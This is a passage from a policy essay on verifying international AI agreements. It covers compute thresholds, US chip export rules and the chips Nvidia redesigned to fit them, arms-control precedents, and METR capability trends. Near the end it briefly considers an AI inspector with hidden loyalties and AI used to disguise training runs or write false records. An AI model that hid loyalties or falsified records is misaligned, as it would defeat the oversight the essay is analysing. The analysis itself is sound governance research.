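*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, gives the best defence of these rules. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts and knows the total before release, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. Outsiders such as cloud companies may be able to check the figure without seeing trade secrets. Large training runs are also expensive, so the rules mostly affect companies that can afford to comply.

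They accept that the link between training compute and capability has weakened, but they found no better measure available before a model's release. They therefore recommend using a compute threshold only to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer examination, and reviewing the threshold regularly. They add that they would probably have recommended something different a year earlier, so their current advice may also become outdated quickly.

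A threshold can misclassify many models and still work as a first filter. If it covers a harmless model, the provider loses some time on paperwork and tests, but can argue for an exemption under EU rules. If it misses a dangerous one, the Commission can designate that model separately, provided somebody notices it. Despite his criticisms, Ansari also calls thresholds a useful way to identify models that need further attention.

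Governments cannot use one compute threshold both to select only the leading models and to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability. Selecting the leading models requires raising the threshold as developers use more compute, while catching every model with the dangerous ability requires lowering it as algorithms improve. With tens of models about to pass it, 10^25 FLOP is already too low to select only the leading models, so the French and German request for a higher number makes sense. But raising the threshold to keep up with the frontier would exempt models whose abilities may have alarmed people two years earlier.

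California's lawmakers chose to deal with the largest AI developers first and leave the spread of older capabilities for later. SB 53 states that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

### Chips designed to fit the limit

American export controls on chips have already been introduced, worked around and revised. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, began requiring a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. The rule covered only chips at or above both of two thresholds. The first was a computing power score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. The second was a rate of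 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips.

Nvidia's A100 chip could perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gave it a score of 4,992, and it exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. It reached both limits, so it needed a licence. By early November, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same computing power but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. The H800, a similar version of its newer H100 chip, followed in March 2023. Both were legal to sell because they stayed under one of the two limits.

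The H800's slower connections were a handicap for large training runs, but engineers could work around them. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800 chips. Its published figures imply that training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, counting only the parameters the model uses for each token. That is about a third of the EU threshold, yet V3 competed with much more expensive American models.

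On 17 October 2023 the bureau announced a revision that dropped the data-exchange limit, so a high computing score alone was enough to require a licence. It also added a measure of computing power per square millimetre of chip, which made it harder to get around the rule by combining many smaller chips. Nvidia had offered the A800, which fitted the old limits, about one month after the original rule. The revision followed about 11 months later.

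Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the revised limits. Its score was 2,368, just under a lower limit of 2,400 in the revised rule. The H20 was much weaker than the H100 for training but had faster memory, which matters a lot when running a finished model. The rule measured computing power just as developers were starting to get more out of the computing done when a model runs. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, warned chipmakers that if they redesigned a chip to get around a limit, she would control it the next day. The government did not require a licence for the H20 until April 2025, about 18 months after the revision.

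| Rule | Chip designed to fit it | Next restriction | Delay between restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | A800, then H800 | October 2023 | 12 months |
| October 2023 | H20 | April 2025 | 18 months |

Since then the rules have changed as much for commercial and diplomatic reasons as for technical ones. The government let H20 sales resume in the summer of 2025, and in January 2026 the bureau agreed to consider applications to sell the H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. The H200's score is more than three times the 2022 limit.

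Twelve months is quick compared with the 27 months it took to add Novichok agents to the chemical schedules after the Salisbury attack. The bureau could act without another country's vote. It also knew exactly which product fell below the limit because Nvidia sold it openly, whereas a state hiding chips from inspectors would not publish their specifications.

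## Which historical lessons apply to AI verification

American officials revised their chip limits within a year partly because they did not need any rival's consent. An international agreement would be harder to keep current, and some specialists doubt that governments could do it at all. They argue that inspectors cannot observe how dangerous an AI system is and must instead count something else, such as chips or computing operations. They also argue that AI changes faster than governments can revise an agreement, so methods designed now will not fit the systems that exist when governments need them.

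Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers arguing that traditional arms control is ill-suited to artificial general intelligence, usually defined as AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Reis and Göttsche (2025), in *We need to rethink AI regulation*, write that earlier approaches to arms control cannot keep up with innovation in AI, but they recommend new control mechanisms. A Lawfare article argues that the problem extends beyond AI. Control lists depend on working groups of technologists and diplomats, who cannot keep the lists current because new technologies now appear too quickly.

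### Indirect measures

Current proposals rely on indirect measures. Scher and Thiergart write that an ideal agreement might let developers proceed only with an approved safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough. They used a limit on training compute as a substitute because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to build an agreement around such cases.

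Nuclear inspectors use indirect measures, since the IAEA tracks uranium and plutonium rather than bombs. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* notes that these metals are rare and give off radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track. An indirect measure works as long as building the dangerous thing requires a lot of what inspectors count. Missile launchers stopped meeting that condition once one missile could carry ten warheads. AI chips meet it for now, but better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given capability.

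An agreement could instead limit what AI systems can do. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests restricting systems that can copy themselves without human help or carry out cyber attacks at a certain level. Such a rule would not need revising whenever algorithms improved. But Finke accepts that nobody has yet defined capability levels in a way that would withstand deliberate evasion.

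Ford doubts that governments would allow this kind of inspection. Showing an inspector a model's weights would amount to handing over the weapon. Even details of the training data could help an adversary, who might plant false material in it. Secure hardware that tests a model without revealing its weights is meant to solve the first problem, but no one has yet shown that it can resist a determined state. The pessimists are right that, for at least the next few years, inspectors would mostly count chips and computing power.

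### Twenty months and five doublings

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates of the doubling time, including those in the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, were close to four months.

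The main Novichok amendment took effect just under 20 months after three governments proposed it. If the length of the tasks AI systems can handle doubled every four months, it would double about five times in that period, for example from one hour to 32 hours. The table repeats the calculation for two faster procedures and two other doubling times.

| Change to the rules | Time taken | Growth at 3 months per doubling | Growth at 4 months | Growth at 7 months |
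|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novichok listing, from proposal to effect | 20 months | About 100-fold | 32-fold | 7-fold |
| US chip limits, from first rule to first revision | 12 months | 16-fold | 8-fold | 3-fold |
| IAEA equipment lists, from Board decision to effect | 4 months | 2.5-fold | 2-fold | 1.5-fold |

METR warns against relying on its newest figures. In March 2026 it corrected its calculations, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent. In May it said its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, a level an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached. It said its June results were not robust. METR does not appear to have published a horizon for the stronger models released since then, such as GPT-6 Astra, so its data cannot show whether the trend held in the second half of 2026.

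Task length also doesn't measure danger directly. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and a model that finishes a task half the time may be useless for work that has to succeed on the first attempt. The trend also comes from a period without an international limit. Finke notes that a cap on training compute would not stop progress, since better data and algorithms would still help. But an effective cap would presumably slow progress, which would give governments somewhat more time to revise their agreement.

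Even with these reservations, the pessimists are right about agreements that change only by consensus. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports accusations that Russia has blocked updates to the control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates exports of arms and sensitive technology. A single member can block updates for years. The pessimists are less convincing about bodies that can act on their own, since the IAEA's Board could in principle change a list within a single doubling. Some rules also hardly depend on the pace of change. A duty to register every AI chip, for example, does not go out of date as algorithms improve, unlike a threshold on training compute.

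### What could outlast a threshold

The 1972 agreements offer some evidence that parts of a verification regime can outlast the limits it was built to check. SALT I's count of launchers soon stopped tracking the number of warheads, but its ban on interfering with the other side's satellites lasted much longer. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten such non-interference clauses, all in bilateral treaties, including the INF Treaty and START. Later negotiators changed what the treaties counted but kept the legal protection for the satellites used to verify the counts.

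According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. Inspectors checked research reactors before they checked all of a state's nuclear facilities. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of the more important long-range ones. The study therefore recommends starting with an incomplete verification system for AI, with methods that governments can expand and legal powers flexible enough to close gaps quickly.

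The study also reports that the strongest system in each of three categories (non-proliferation, arms limits and test bans) had no known major failures. This is limited evidence of reliability, because states are known to have attempted only a few serious violations, and an undetected violation would not appear in the record. The comparison with the earlier systems is still informative, because those missed major violations, notably in Iraq.

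Verification methods also take time to develop. Scher and Thiergart argue that work on several of them, including tamper-resistant processors and better protection for model weights, has to start early. A government that waits for AI to stop changing so quickly before funding this work would have nothing to install when it wanted an agreement.

The long lead times also support the pessimists' case, since a device that takes four years to develop could arrive after the training method it was designed to detect has disappeared. It therefore makes sense to start by funding methods that depend little on how developers train their models. A register of chips depends only on AI running on recognisable chips, and a processor that inspectors can reprogram is more adaptable than a fixed one. Limits on connection speeds and systems that recognise training from its power use are riskier investments.

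Some records are also much easier to create early. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that if world powers began tracking all AI chips now, secret data centres would be much less likely. It also suggests an early ban on placing data centres in bunkers or on submarines. Such a ban resembles the 1972 promises against deliberate concealment, and governments could adopt it before agreeing on any limit on what data centres do.

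Trained inspectors should remain useful as well, provided the inspectorate can keep them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that the OPCW loses expertise because it limits its inspectors to seven years. An AI inspectorate with the same rule would lose people whom companies were already trying to hire.

Even if the verification equipment and experience became obsolete within a few years, an agreement could still have been worth making. A compute limit that slowed the largest developers for three years would give safety researchers three more years to work and governments time to prepare. Its value would depend on how they used that time. The Interim Agreement of 1972 is a warning, since both sides used its five years to add warheads.

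### Counting several things, and counting early

New START set three limits at once, and an AI agreement could similarly limit chips, training compute and performance on capability tests. A developer that stayed below the compute limit by using a more efficient algorithm might still exceed the limit on test performance.

A rule with several thresholds is harder to get around if reaching any one of them triggers it, because a developer then has to stay below all of them. The American chip rule of 2022 applied only to chips that reached both of its thresholds, so Nvidia could get around it by lowering one figure.

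Limits on several units can still all miss the same system. Russia's Poseidon torpedo fell outside all three of New START's limits because each counted some part of the same familiar weapons. Limits on chips and training compute overlap in much the same way, and a small, efficient model could escape both. Capability tests overlap less with the other two measures but are the least developed of the three. Each extra unit also requires inspectors to see more, which makes an agreement harder to negotiate.

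Another measure is to impose a limit before anyone has finished testing, as a ban on MIRV flight tests could have done in mid-1969. For AI, this would mean agreeing to limit an ability, such as conducting AI research without human help, before any developer had a system with that ability.

This is the most attractive of the measures in principle and probably the hardest to obtain, because the leading country has to give up its lead when that lead seems most valuable. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A ban would look unfair to China if it froze that gap, and to the United States if it let China close it. An early example is the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear technology. One of the 43 studies reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) concludes that the Soviet Union rejected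 the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

AI developers test their systems indoors, so other countries cannot track the tests by radar as they can missile tests. Nobody outside a company can tell how close a model is to completion unless the company reports its results or lets evaluators in. Governments would have to define the forbidden ability and arrange access in advance, because there might be only a few months between the first warning signs and a finished system.

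### A broad ban, a short list and a body to revise it

An AI agreement could follow the structure of the Chemical Weapons Convention. It might ban training systems with certain abilities, whatever the method, and list the chips, sites and training methods that developers must declare.

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, has worked for years on rules that can survive new technology, which he calls innovation-proof governance. His *Innovation-Proof Governance for Military AI?* (2019) warned that rules aimed narrowly at "killer robots" could miss other military uses of AI. It distinguishes direct disruption, when a new capability does not fit the categories in existing law, from indirect disruption, when the technology changes the risks or what states want. Novichok agents were partly a case of direct disruption, because the Chemical Weapons Convention banned them but did not originally include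 them in its lists of chemicals.

*A Review of Matthijs M. Maas' Book, Architectures of Global AI Governance* (Rayón-Viña, 2026) explains that Maas advises governments to regulate the social changes a technology makes possible and pay less attention to the device. It also describes a conflict Maas finds hard to resolve between general rules, which last longer but can become too broad to be useful, and precise rules, which are easier to apply consistently. The chemical treaty shows one way to have both, by combining a general ban with a precise list. The list is essential for verification because inspectors can't examine a social change the way they can examine a chip.

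The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans biological weapons in broad terms, shows what happens when a treaty has no formal inspection process. Wasil and colleagues recount that the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme under the treaty until defectors exposed it. This gap is common. Wan and colleagues found that nearly 40 percent of the 128 arms control agreements they studied had no oversight of any kind.

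The known weakness of the chemical weapons approach is that its broad ban mostly works after an attack, which might be too late for AI. If a developer secretly trained a banned model and someone copied it, discovering the violation would do little to contain the model.

Somebody has to update the list. Wasil and colleagues conclude from their case studies that the governing bodies of AI agreements will need strong technical expertise of their own. Maas (2019), in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, likewise draws attention to the role of organised expert communities in the history of nuclear weapons. But a lack of expertise does not explain why the IAEA's simple procedure for updating its equipment lists went unused, or why the European Commission was slow to revise its compute threshold.

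It might help if an agreement's numerical limits changed every six months as a technical body recommends, unless a majority of members voted against the change. Governments that oppose an update would then have to win support, rather than those that want one. The Chemical Weapons Convention's procedure for technical changes is somewhat similar, but a single objection causes a long delay.

The body would also need to know whether to raise or lower the limits. Finke expects the limit on training compute to rise in stages as AI becomes safer to develop, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Both reasons could apply in the same year, and companies with money at stake would press for a higher limit. Finke warns that they would also work to satisfy whatever formal condition the agreement set, whether or not the risk had fallen.

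### Expiry dates and warnings

Finke examined eight agreements, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement. None specified how to tell when it had achieved its purpose and could end. Their exit terms mainly covered states that wanted to leave early. For AI, Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end.

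An expiry date would force governments to review limits that might have become useless. But it does not guarantee a replacement, as New START showed. Finke also warns that developers who expected an agreement to lapse could prepare for a surge afterwards, and that lobbyists could organise around a known date. At the recent rate, five years would contain 15 doublings. Extrapolating the trend that far would be unwise, but the numbers in such an agreement would probably need several revisions before it expired.

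Finke would also let a party withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, a period chosen because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. The notice period is meant for cases where a country outside the agreement is catching up, but it would also help a member planning a breakout, who could build the data centres first and give notice later. Only good monitoring of construction would make such a short period safe.

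Harris's separation of warning from verification may be the easiest lesson to apply. Inspectors would check whether developers were keeping to the limits, while a separate office would study new training methods, incidents and capability test results to judge whether the limits still restrained anything dangerous. That office would look for what Maas calls indirect disruption, which inspectors have no reason to report because it breaks no rule.

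Governments often ignore warnings, as they did with MIRVs and Novichok agents. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) argues that major change in international institutions requires a crisis. The history of the Additional Protocol supports this, because the IAEA gained its new powers only after the discovery of Iraq's programme.

If that is right, a warning office should spend much of its time drafting amendments before a crisis. Preparation made the formal negotiation of the Additional Protocol quick, but officials began preparing only after the discovery. If drafts were ready beforehand, governments could use the short period in which they are willing to act. The office would also need a right to information, so an AI agreement would have to require parties to report some of the activities it allows.

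### Where the analogy fails

Hatz lists the differences between AI and nuclear weapons that critics of the comparison cite most often, including the speed of AI, the role of private companies and the lack of an event like Hiroshima to produce agreement about the danger. Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful, partly because finding out why a nuclear method would fail for AI is itself a lesson. That is fair, but some of these differences undermine particular measures more than others do.

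The most serious problem for AI verification is copying. Inspectors who watch a crew cut up a missile know there is one fewer, but deleting a model proves very little because its owner may have kept a copy on a few storage drives. Governments therefore cannot count models as they counted launchers, and they cannot reliably reverse a violation. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* concludes that arms control is a good precedent for setting AI rules but not for enforcing them, since nobody can inspect a model as they would a reactor. This is true of a finished model that has already spread, but it is too sweeping as a general claim because AI still depends on chips and data centres, which inspectors can visit. Scher and Thiergart therefore emphasise strong security that keeps a model's weights inside a closely monitored data centre.

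Private companies design and own the leading AI systems, whereas governments owned the missiles and test sites. Private ownership need not prevent inspection, since the OPCW inspects privately owned chemical plants every year and governments can require companies to admit inspectors. Companies pose a greater difficulty because they may know far more than the officials negotiating for them, and may move work, staff or money to a country outside the agreement.

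Civilian use creates a harder problem. Sarin has no civilian use, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out, but the same chips can train a medical model or a cyber weapon. Inspectors would often have to judge whether an ability is dangerous, whereas under the older treaties they checked whether an object was present. Ford recalls that talks on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed because civilian industry already used the relevant technology everywhere. The United States rejected one proposed method because it was concerned about proprietary information, according to Wasil and colleagues. Chatham House sees similar obstacles for AI, judging that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to model weights and training processes, and that the United States prefers to shield its companies from regulation.

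One response is to design permitted equipment to differ from restricted equipment, as SALT II did with launchers. Hatz reviews a study that draws the same lesson from the INF Treaty. For AI, this could mean chips that can run models but not train them, if engineers could build such chips and training remained the dangerous activity.

AI might also help the inspectors, which has no real parallel among the older cases. Ford suggests that new sensors combined with AI could detect what states try to hide, and might change verification as much as the CORONA satellites did in the 1960s. Scher and Thiergart describe an AI system, trusted by both governments, that could examine each side's code or test its models and report only whether they met the rules, so no foreign official would see the secrets. That would ease the conflict between transparency and security that limited many earlier agreements.

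Both governments would first have to trust the AI inspector, and checking it for hidden loyalties may be as hard as checking the models it inspects. A government could also use AI to disguise its training runs or write false records. Maas's dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Governance under Change*, examines the wider problem of governing a technology with institutions that the technology is changing.

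Scher and Thiergart also suggest that developers could train AI systems to refuse work that violates an international agreement. If AI systems came to do much of the work of building new models, a secret project would struggle to find people or AI systems willing to help. They think such training is probably feasible for systems like those of 2024, given a few years of research, but may be extremely difficult for much more capable ones.
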